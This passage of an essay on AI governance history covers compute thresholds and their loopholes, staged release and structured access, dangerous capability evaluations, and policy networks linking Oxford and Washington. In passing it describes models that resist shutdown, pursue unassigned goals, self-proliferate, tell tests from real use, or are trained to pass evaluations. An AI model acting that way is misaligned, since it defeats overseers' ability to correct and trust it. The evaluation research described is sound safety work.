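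Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They doubted that these improvements would let a model match others trained with hundreds of times more compute. They also wanted to count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released soon afterwards, showed that a tenfold margin might not be enough, at least for some abilities.

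Developers can also use a large model's output to train a small one, a technique called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this alongside inference and fine-tuning as a way to get a capable model without crossing a threshold. A regulator that knows about the large model might not know about the people who copied its abilities.

These objections apply more to training thresholds than to compute governance as a whole. Running a popular model takes a lot of compute, so data centres could still report very large deployments. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90 percent of its AI workload. But a criminal who ran one copy of a stolen model would need perhaps a few dozen chips, and would probably escape notice.

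Decentralised training causes a different problem, because it could hide large runs from cloud companies. If developers learn to split a run efficiently across many small data centres, they would use about as much compute in total and have the same legal duty to report it, but no single cloud company would see the whole run. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that American proposals for customer checks at data centres also relied on compute thresholds. SB 1047, for example, would have required checks only on customers who used enough compute to train a model that the bill covered, so someone could have avoided them by buying a little compute from each of many providers.

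Sastry and colleagues expected that decentralised training on this scale would still take enormous resources, which only a few organisations have. Shavit's inspectors could partly cope with it, because they sample chips wherever the chips are. But they would have to treat all owners' chips as a single pool, which requires many more inspections. They would also miss a training run on gaming hardware, which Shavit left out of the directory to protect people's privacy.

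### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found a "clear lack of consensus". Some experts supported well-designed thresholds, while others, like Hooker, wanted to avoid them. A third group would use them only alongside measures closer to the actual risk.

Lawmakers kept using compute thresholds mainly for practical reasons. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts many of the criticisms of the thresholds but says they survived because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for pragmatic compromises between what lawmakers care about and what they can measure, since most risks increase gradually but a threshold has to draw a line.

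Some campaigners for a pause in AI development want to put compute thresholds to a much more drastic use than Heim and Koessler defended. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using them to trigger a halt to development, with an expert panel revising them as algorithms improve. If a threshold only triggers a report, a mistake creates unnecessary paperwork for a company, but a mistaken pause could stop a harmless project altogether.

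*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that compute thresholds give priority to what officials can inspect at ports and in data centres over what people intend to do with AI and how armed forces use it. Large companies may gain influence if they help to define and audit how compute is measured.

The NeurIPS paper suggests that researchers study a compromise, a threshold based on both compute and test results. It might catch some of the small but capable models that a compute threshold misses. But officials would learn about those models only after developers had trained them, without the early warning that made compute attractive.

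## Work on model release and outside testing, 2018 to May 2023

A compute threshold can identify the models that deserve attention, but someone still has to find out what those models can do and decide who may use them. Researchers at Oxford came to these problems through the older question of whether AI researchers should publish everything they make.

In 2018 researchers usually published their code with their papers, and often the trained model too. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether this openness helped criminals and hostile states. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors included Dafoe and Garfinkel, along with others from Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. They looked about five years ahead, at attacks on computers, physical attacks with drones and other machines, and attacks on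 politics. Spear phishing, for example, takes a lot of work because each fraudulent message is tailored to one victim, and they expected AI to let attackers do it on a large scale.

Most of their suggestions were topics for further research, but several reappeared in the 2023 agenda. They wanted AI developers to make extensive use of red-teaming, a practice borrowed from computer security. They asked whether researchers in risky areas should assess the dangers of a result before publishing it. They also raised the idea of "central access licensing", in which customers use a service such as image recognition without getting the software behind it. They stressed the benefits of openness, and warned companies not to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

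### GPT-2 and staged release

A year later OpenAI tried some of this with GPT-2, which it introduced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page or more of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it withheld the full model and published a version less than a tenth of the size. In May 2019 it released a somewhat larger version and shared the biggest ones with selected partners. OpenAI called this staged release, and the delay between stages was meant to give people time to study each version and see how others used it.

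The GPT-2 announcement had an unusually direct link to the 2018 report. Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both, and Dafoe commented on a draft of the announcement. But OpenAI also had other motives. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, drew on 42 interviews with AI researchers. In it, a senior member of OpenAI recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit in an airport and being alarmed at how good it was. Staff also wanted to set a precedent before models became more dangerous. They had noticed Google researchers describing the generation of long, realistic articles as an exciting application, and wanted to speak first.

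Staged release works only if nobody else releases a similar model in the meantime. This condition was hard to meet for GPT-2, because the model was fairly cheap to train and most of the methods were public. The people who reproduced it included an undergraduate. Shevlane points out that papers at one large AI conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, which OpenAI had no means of coordinating.

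Many researchers also disliked the policy. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, since GPT-2 was only slightly better than earlier models on some standard measures. Others complained that they could have helped identify the risks if OpenAI had let them study the full model.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives a later example of how staged release can fail. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

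Researchers also disagreed on theoretical grounds about whether openness makes people safer. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders because they can fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers had applied this conclusion to their own field too readily. Publication helps defenders less if no adequate defence exists, and it helps attackers less if they would have discovered the same thing anyway.

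Researchers outside Oxford made similar proposals. In 2021 the Stanford paper *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended independent audits during a staged release. It suggested that a neutral board choose who got early access, because auditors chosen by the developer might worry about losing access if they published unflattering results.

### Structured access

Staged release only delays the moment when a developer gives up control of a model. Toby Shevlane proposed that developers keep control permanently by letting people use a model only through a service the developer runs. He called this "structured access".

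Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for GovAI's blog, uses GPT-3 as its main example. Researchers could send the model text and study its replies, and companies could build it into products if OpenAI approved. Users could later adapt the model with their own data. OpenAI's rules banned some uses, such as targeted political advertising. OpenAI could watch for violations, cut off anyone who broke the rules, and restrict or withdraw the model if it turned out to be harmful.

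Outside researchers pay for this arrangement. They could measure GPT-3's biases and how often it gave false answers, but they couldn't examine its weights to find out why. They also needed the developer's cooperation. Shevlane suggested several remedies:

- Researchers could send in code for the developer to run on the model, and get back the results without seeing the weights.
- Developers could provide saved versions from earlier in training, so that outsiders could study how an ability developed.
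- Researchers could have special accounts with deeper access than commercial customers.
- A neutral third party could decide which uses to allow, and governments could require developers to let outsiders study widely used models.

Shevlane named and defended structured access, a practice that already existed. OpenAI was running GPT-3 this way, and the 2018 report had suggested something similar. Companies also had a commercial reason to keep their weights private, so the spread of structured access is poor evidence that the safety argument persuaded them. But structured access was useful to regulators, because if a model stays on its developer's computers, a government has one organisation to deal with, and an order to change or withdraw the model can still have an effect.

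### The misuse-use tradeoff

Restrictions on access also stop people from doing useful things. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, called this the misuse-use tradeoff and proposed a way to think about it:

value of a restriction = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm the restriction prevents divided by the share of that benefit it destroys. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than the benefit lost.

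One of their cases was MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs and normally penalises toxic ones. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

Suppose the owner of such a program put it behind an interface that blocked highly toxic designs. In this invented example, there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and each misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, so the value ratio is 100/1,000, or 0.1. If the filter stops 90 percent of the misuse and 1 percent of the legitimate use, the targetedness ratio is 90. The product of the two ratios is 9, so the filter is well worth having. If each misuse instead did 10,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the value ratio would be 10, and withdrawing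 the program would be better than leaving it unrestricted.

The method is more useful for organising an argument than for settling one, because nobody has a reliable figure for the average harm of a rare catastrophe. MegaSyn presented a further difficulty because its creators had used public data and software, so a determined person could build another. Anderljung and Hazell thought it was still worth reducing the number of people able to do so, but expected that controls outside AI, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, would probably matter more.

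They generally preferred measures that acted later, such as removing harmful content or punishing the culprit, because by then people know more about what a user is doing. They supported restrictions on AI capabilities when those later measures were too weak, the potential harm was very large, or the restriction barely affected legitimate users. To judge whether these conditions hold, a developer has to know which dangerous abilities its model has.

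### "Model evaluation for extreme risks"

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) set out how to look for such abilities and what to do about them. Shevlane and his co-author Dafoe were by then at Google DeepMind. The other authors included Garfinkel and Anderljung of GovAI, Leung, who had moved to OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at AI companies.

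"Model evaluation for extreme risks" used the term "extreme risks" for harms such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a war between states. It called for alignment evaluations as well as dangerous capability evaluations. Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do, such as whether it resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it. A model that can write malicious code is dangerous in a criminal's hands even if it never attacks anyone unprompted, whereas a model with harmful tendencies but few abilities can't do much damage.

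The authors listed nine dangerous capabilities:

| Capability | What testers might look for |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws in software |
| Deception | Telling convincing lies and keeping them consistent |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Talking people into false beliefs or unethical acts |
| Political strategy | Planning how to gain influence among many competing actors |
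| Weapons acquisition | Giving usable instructions for a biological weapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Carrying out plans with many steps and adapting to obstacles |
| AI development | Building or improving other dangerous AI systems |
| Situational awareness | Telling a test from real use |
| Self-proliferation | Escaping its computers, earning money and running copies of itself |

Some of this work had begun. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind had a game in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

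Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to affect decisions throughout a model's development and use. Before a large training run, developers would test earlier and smaller models and try to predict what the new one could do. They would test again at intervals during training. If the results were worrying, they could pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. In a mature system, a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

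Before release, the developer's staff, independent researchers and professional auditors would examine the model. Rules could set a minimum time for this, so that a company could not rush it. The developer would then release the model gradually, keep watching it, and test it again after significant updates. Even a model that only the company's engineers used might need testing first, since it could insert hidden flaws into their code. Developers would report alarming results to regulators and to each other, and guard dangerous models more closely against theft.

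Besides advising companies, the authors suggested that policymakers make outside audits compulsory for highly capable models and set up formal reporting of test results. These proposals, together with approval for risky training runs, cover much of the agenda of the July 2023 paper, which came out two months later and shared several authors.

The authors acknowledged that testing has weaknesses. People had used GPT-3 for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance, so an early test would have underestimated it. Some abilities appear only in larger models, which makes them hard to predict by testing small models. Developers could also train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests, so the authors suggested that auditors keep some tests secret.

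Alignment evaluations were the harder of the two to build. If a model outputs a claim that it doesn't mind being shut down, researchers learn little about what it would do with a real chance to prevent a shutdown. The authors therefore also wanted researchers to study how models work internally. They called testing necessary but insufficient, and worried that a good result might give people false confidence.

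### The expert survey of spring 2023

That spring GovAI also surveyed experts on their support for such measures. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The researchers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement.

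On average, 85 percent of respondents agreed with each statement. For risk assessment before deployment and for dangerous capability evaluations the figure was 98 percent, or all but one person. Outside audits, red-teaming and restrictions on how people use a model reached 98 percent too. Support was weaker for telling governments or competitors anything in advance:

| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
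| Risk assessment before deployment | 1.9 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.9 |
| Outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pausing if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Registering large training runs with a government | 1.1 |
| Notifying a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notifying other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

Company staff agreed with the statements more strongly overall than academics did, but less strongly on notifying a government before deployment, where they averaged 0.5 and academics averaged 1.5. The sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant, though it fits the suspicion that companies prefer duties they can carry out themselves.

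The 98 percent figures are less impressive than they sound. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew. They invited few specialists from fields such as aviation or nuclear safety. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and two at Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. Seven of the 33 had co-written "Model evaluation for extreme risks". Support for dangerous capability evaluations was to be expected from this group.

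The statements were also vague. People can easily agree that companies should commission audits when nobody has said who will do them, what they will cost or what happens if a model fails. The survey is good evidence that people already working on AI safety and governance, including many inside the companies, agreed on the broad outline, but it doesn't measure how far other experts shared their view.

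### Testing by 2026

Leading AI companies now routinely test models for dangerous capabilities before release. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, calls these evaluations central to understanding catastrophic risk and begins its account with Shevlane and colleagues. Test results have affected some releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that further testing would find dangerous knowledge about weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that most evaluations still tend to underestimate the worst risks.

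Outside testers still need permission to test models. The US government asked American developers not to give their new models to Britain's state testing institute before release, then reversed the decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites an October 2026 Telegraph report.

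## How Oxford researchers and ideas reached Washington, 2019 to 2023

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so rules for frontier models would depend heavily on the US government. From 2019, several people who had worked with FHI or GovAI took jobs at think tanks in Washington, and some of their new colleagues went on to the White House. Open Philanthropy funded groups on both sides of the Atlantic. But researchers can change jobs without spreading a particular idea, and groups with the same donor may still develop their proposals separately.

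### From Oxford to Georgetown

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in early 2019 to advise policymakers on new technologies and national security. According to Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, it was the largest American centre on AI and policy.

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He had worked at FHI earlier in his career, though his CSET biography, *Jason Matheny*, mentions only "Oxford University". He left Oxford before GovAI existed, and by 2016 he was helping to lead the White House's strategic plan for AI research.

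Some of his staff had closer ties to GovAI. Helen Toner had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy, then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as a GovAI research affiliate before becoming CSET's director of strategy. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes her as a lead co-author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. According to CSET, Carrick Flynn was GovAI's founding assistant director before he became a research fellow at Georgetown.

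At CSET, Remco Zwetsloot studied the AI workforce, immigration and technology transfer to China while he was also a GovAI affiliate and a doctoral student, according to CSET's *Remco Zwetsloot*. Roxanne Heston helped with research at GovAI, became an analyst at CSET and then went to the State Department as a fellow, according to CSET's *Roxanne Heston*.

People with ties to the Oxford group were a minority at CSET. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant that launched the centre, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, names eight members of the founding team, of whom only Matheny and Toner had worked with FHI or GovAI. Four of the others had worked in government, at places such as the CIA and the Pentagon. CSET grew to 63 full-time staff by 2023, so most of its work came from people with no connection to the Oxford group.

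The connection has lasted, however. Toner, who became CSET's interim head in September 2025 and is now its executive director, also sits on GovAI's board.

### From Georgetown to the White House and RAND

One of CSET's aims was to prepare its staff for government jobs, and some soon took such jobs. Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021. He held three posts at once, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024), including coordinator for technology at the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy.

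At least three other people from CSET joined the White House. Tarun Chhabra became senior director for technology at the council. Saif Khan, who had studied computer chips at CSET, became a director at the council and later advised the Commerce Secretary on AI. Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, joined at Matheny's request. Khan's biographies at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, and IFP, a think tank, list no post at Oxford.

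Buchanan was appointed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying him and the federal government reimbursed it each month, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Taxpayers therefore ultimately paid his salary, although Open Philanthropy was CSET's main donor. Buchanan said he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

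Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and the next month became head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that advises government. Lennart Heim later moved to RAND directly from GovAI, which still lists him as an adjunct fellow. GovAI's affiliates also include Eric Drexler of RAND Europe and Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who consults for RAND on AI. GovAI's list dates from 2026, so it is better evidence of how close the two organisations became than of how they worked together in 2023.

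Zwetsloot later co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays many of their salaries. Horizon gave people without an Oxford background a way into the same jobs.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest funder of this work in Washington and had been the largest funder of GovAI's work in Oxford. The sums below come from its grant pages and from Politico's October 2023 report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

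| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launching the centre, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, over three years |
| 2022 | Horizon | nearly $3 million | The first group of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Research on risks from advanced AI |
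| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Research on biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Work on emerging technology |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | A training programme and a research fund |

CSET announced its second large grant as $42 million, the figure news reports usually give. Matheny could decide how to spend all four gifts to RAND.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy said it wanted to fund a think tank on security because it thought American national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could make an arms race worse. It considered Matheny unusually attentive to such risks and respected by the people he would have to persuade.

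Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring about harmful regulation, so its original grant is unlikely to have been part of a plan to license AI companies. Open Philanthropy's view of regulation may have changed by 2023, when AI was far more capable and the organization was funding RAND.

The funder also said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, and five months later the funder gave CSET another $38.9 million.

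All the recipients said they were independent. A CSET spokesperson told Politico that the centre had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. CSET's *Funding Policy* says that the centre does not advocate for policies, and that staff must disclose outside interests, which managers review twice a year. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines stopped any funder from influencing its analysis. Horizon said its fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals and that it did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risks from AI.

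A donor can have a great deal of influence without telling anyone what to write, even if these statements are true. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly because it believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a reasonable cost. Its money let him hire dozens of researchers, and experts with other priorities had no comparable sum. Critics have accused the whole network of serving AI companies, a charge that does not rest only on these grants.

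Open Philanthropy funded each group directly rather than through Oxford, so the grants show that the groups appealed to the same donor, but not that GovAI's ideas had reached Washington.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced new limits on selling China chips for supercomputers and for training advanced AI models in data centres, as well as software and much of the equipment for making advanced chips. The government said it wanted to limit China's access to high-end chips with military applications. An analyst told The Wire China that the restricted chips made up roughly one percent of the world market.

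Like compute governance, the controls rely on a concentrated supply chain and leave ordinary electronics alone, so the idea for them may have come from Oxford.

CSET had been working on semiconductor export controls since at least 2020. Khan described each stage of chip production and where the United States and its allies had an advantage. In February 2020 Flynn published a brief that argued for tighter controls. Khan and Flynn also wrote a paper proposing that several countries jointly restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and advanced chips. Khan testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about the importance of American leadership in chips and AI.

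Several people from CSET were then in a position to act on this research. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the administration's chip restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny had left the White House four months before the administration announced the restrictions, though work on them may have begun while he was there.

The dates make it hard to credit GovAI with the idea. Dafoe's 2018 agenda mentioned that computing power could be restricted, but did not propose a policy. Anderljung and Carlier's list of research ideas on compute came out in 2021, after CSET's first papers on chips, and the fullest version of the argument followed in 2024. Flynn is the clearest link, since he had helped run GovAI before he wrote about export controls. But he wrote about them in Washington, with a colleague who had trained in physics and law and had no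 known Oxford post.

American officials also had their own reasons for the policy. The United States had long used export controls to prevent the spread of advanced chips and the means of making them, according to a summary in CSET's *Saif Khan*. In September 2022 the national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, said the country needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*. Earlier policy had aimed for a lead on a sliding scale.

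Sullivan's goal sounds much like the pursuit of superiority that had worried Open Philanthropy in 2019. It has some connection to the Oxford research, because Dafoe had also asked about the dangers of a narrow lead. But people could support the controls just to slow down China's armed forces, without any view on whether advanced AI might escape human control.

CSET has claimed a more modest influence. Its director, Dewey Murdick, wrote in its 2023 annual report that early research on chip supply chains had laid part of the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. He did not claim credit for the export controls.

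On this evidence, the policy arose in Washington. CSET probably made it more precise, through its research and by supplying officials who understood the industry. How much CSET contributed is uncertain, because the evidence mostly shows who held which job and does not trace any particular rule to a CSET paper.

### The push for licensing

The idea of licensing advanced AI reached Congress through RAND. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. In the spring of 2023, Alstott wrote a detailed proposal for a licensing system that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI.

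On 19 April Alstott emailed the proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email's contents to Politico and said Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it wasn't final.

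Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI research that same month. RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations. The timing alone is weak evidence against RAND's statement, because 40 people had seen a detailed proposal by 19 April, and work on it probably began before the grant.

Matheny testified to the House Science Committee on 22 June, at a hearing where Murdick, his successor at CSET, also appeared. According to Politico, Matheny recommended licensing both to the committee and in the *Washington Post*.

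Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, published principles for regulating AI in June. By October he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had a framework for legislation requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. The framework was the most prominent licensing plan in Congress that year.

RAND may have influenced the framework. Alstott's proposal was circulating among congressional staff months earlier, and Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on licensing, but said the senator made his own decisions. In his email, Alstott said how many staff had seen his proposal but did not name them, so the email doesn't show whether anyone in either senator's office had seen it.

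The senators could also have got the idea elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI. So had Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, who had received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2020. The idea had also been circulating since before ChatGPT.

People in this network also disagreed about licensing. In June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Clark was another co-author of the 2018 malicious-use report, and Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in Anthropic.

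Oxford seems to have played a small part in the push for licensing. Alstott was sharing his proposal about three months before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared. Some of its authors may have exchanged ideas with people at RAND beforehand, but Alstott's known connections to the network are through Matheny and effective altruism. The best-documented campaign for licences therefore began in Washington, while researchers close to GovAI were working on a more cautious version of the same idea.

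### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND had a more direct part in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. At an internal meeting that month, Matheny said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important action that the White House would take the following week. The Washington Examiner reported the remark in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The export controls were probably the revised chip rules of October 2023, since most of the work on the 2022 rules would have taken place before he joined RAND.

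People disagree about how much of the order RAND wrote. In a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2024) to Matheny, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. According to the report, they were especially involved in section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

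Both accounts could be accurate, because an adviser may submit early recommendations as draft text that officials then rewrite. Only the drafts would show how much of the adviser's text remained. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order.

Cruz also argued that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. This overlap is weaker evidence of Alstott's influence than it seems, because he testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. Officials had probably written much of it by then, and Alstott may have been recommending measures he knew they were considering. Cruz was also hostile to both the administration and RAND. His letter accused the administration of using AI rules to censor Americans, and treated RAND's earlier research on disinformation as part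 of the same effort.

Matheny's remark is more persuasive because he made it to his own staff before the order became controversial. The head of a think tank has some reason to exaggerate its influence, but RAND's spokesperson later confirmed that RAND had contributed.

RAND's staff are therefore the clearest case of people from this network helping to write American policy, but RAND's connection to Oxford in 2023 was loose. Matheny had worked at Oxford many years earlier, and RAND and GovAI shared a major donor and an interest in catastrophic risks. The order's reporting rules resembled proposals that GovAI's researchers had studied, such as registering large training runs with a government. But RAND's staff could have taken those proposals from published papers or arrived at them independently.

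## Who wrote the July 2023 paper and what it proposed

While Jeff Alstott's licensing proposal was circulating in Congress, a larger group was writing a more cautious one. Anderljung and colleagues posted *Frontier AI Regulation* online on 6 July 2023. The paper had 24 authors, who disagreed about some basic questions. It discussed licences at length but stopped short of recommending them.

### The authors

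Six people led the work: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, the economist Anton Korinek, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. GovAI's *Webinar*, held that summer to discuss the paper, introduced Anderljung and O'Keefe as the lead authors. The other 18 authors helped with the writing, research or editing, sent detailed comments, or took part in a workshop on a draft. The authors warned on the first page that, because the group was so large, individual authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and that they did not speak for their employers.

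| Main employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| GovAI | Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett, Robert Trager |
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart, Lewis Ho |
| Microsoft | Eric Horvitz |
| Cohere | Sara Hooker |
| Universities | Anton Korinek (Virginia), Shahar Avin (Cambridge), Justin Bullock (Washington), Tantum Collins and Yonadav Shavit (Harvard), Gillian Hadfield and Noam Kolt (Toronto) |
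| Think tanks and other non-profits | Jess Whittlestone, Tim Fist, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Ben Chang, Divya Siddarth |
| Akin Gump, a law firm | Alan Hayes, Kevin Wolf |

Only three authors worked mainly for GovAI, the same number as for OpenAI. The Oxford connection is stronger if earlier and part-time posts count. At least four of the six lead authors had ties to GovAI: Anderljung, Leung, Whittlestone and Korinek, who led its work on the economics of AI.

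Anderljung had also spent much of 2022 on loan to the UK Cabinet Office, where he advised on Britain's approach to regulating AI, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him.

Soon after publication, Anderljung said in an online discussion that the paper's main value was in getting people from many organisations to argue together for regulating frontier models. He knew this made the recommendations weaker but thought it was worth it. He also worried that loud calls from industry for burdensome rules could backfire, because people would suspect the companies' motives. Bullock described the project similarly, as a search for things the group could agree on.

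The paper is therefore a poor guide to what any one author wanted. Anderljung favoured something like licensing, ideally for training especially risky models as well as for releasing them. Hooker published the best-known critique of compute thresholds a year later. Avin published his own draft scheme, *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* (2023), only a week after the joint paper came out.

Seven of the authors worked for AI developers, and Shavit worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in their summary for GovAI that readers might suspect a bias towards the companies' interests, and called the suspicion healthy.

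### What counts as frontier AI

The paper defined frontier AI as foundation models that might severely endanger the public, for example by designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation on a large scale or evading human control.

Under this definition, a model can count as frontier AI before anyone has shown it to be dangerous. The authors didn't think any general-purpose model of mid-2023 was dangerous enough to qualify. They were writing mainly about the next generation, especially models trained with much more compute than any before. They were unsure how likely those models were to have dangerous capabilities, but thought the chance was high enough to justify rules aimed at them.

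A program that does only one dangerous thing, such as designing toxins, falls outside the definition because it is not a foundation model. The authors thought developers of such programs would be easier to hold liable because their intent is easier to establish.

Some of the authors preferred to define frontier AI by novelty, so that the term would cover any attempt to develop new and broad abilities, for example by training a model with more compute than those already in use. A regulator could apply this definition without first judging how dangerous a model might be. But the definition would cover harmless models and miss a dangerous one that was slightly less advanced than the leading models.

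"Model evaluation for extreme risks" used the term "frontier" AI models in May 2023, although Anderljung and Korinek wrote in January 2024 that the July paper had introduced it. The May paper applied the term to models that were roughly as capable as the best existing ones, or more so, and that also differed from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. The July paper quotes that definition and contributes its own, which defines the class by its danger to the public.

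### Why rules on use would not be enough

"Frontier AI Regulation" argued that frontier models had three features that would defeat rules on how people use AI, which it called the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem.

Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. As they add compute, parameters and data, a model's overall error rate usually falls smoothly, but its performance on a particular task may jump. Researchers had seen such jumps in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might be able to do.

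Some of a model's abilities emerge only after release, when customers train it further on their own data, connect it to a calculator or a search engine, or build programs that call it many times. Users also find better ways to prompt it. Years after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that typing "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

Some researchers think the sudden jumps are an illusion created by the way people score the tests. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets a point only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 80 to 99 percent, its chance of getting the point rises from 0.1 to 11 to 90 percent. The model has improved steadily, but the score makes it look as if the ability appeared suddenly.

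In an appendix, the authors replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. A smoother measure might predict the jump, but researchers often don't know in advance which measure to use. For example, it isn't obvious whether a wrong answer to a sum is better if it is numerically close or if it results from a single slip, such as multiplying instead of dividing. The reply is a good one for a regulator, because a jump is still a surprise if nobody had the measure that could have predicted it.

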